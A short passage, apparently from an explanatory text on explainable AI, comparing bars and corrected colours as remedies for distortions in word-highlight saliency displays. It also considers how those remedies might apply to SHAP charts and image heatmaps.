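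Bars removed the effect of word length, since a long word gets no more coloured area than a short one. Corrected colours replaced this effect with a different, equally serious distortion. Schuff and colleagues report that the correction removed a drift in people's ratings over the course of the study, but the drift was not statistically significant with ordinary colours in this study, so the evidence for this benefit is weak. Neither remedy reduced most of the other influences, such as how a word's shade ranked within its sentence.

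SHAP charts for tables already use bars, so this remedy would help them little. Heatmaps might benefit more, because a large region could seem more important than a small one of the same colour. Software could add a bar for each region of a photograph, but none of the studies described here has tested this.
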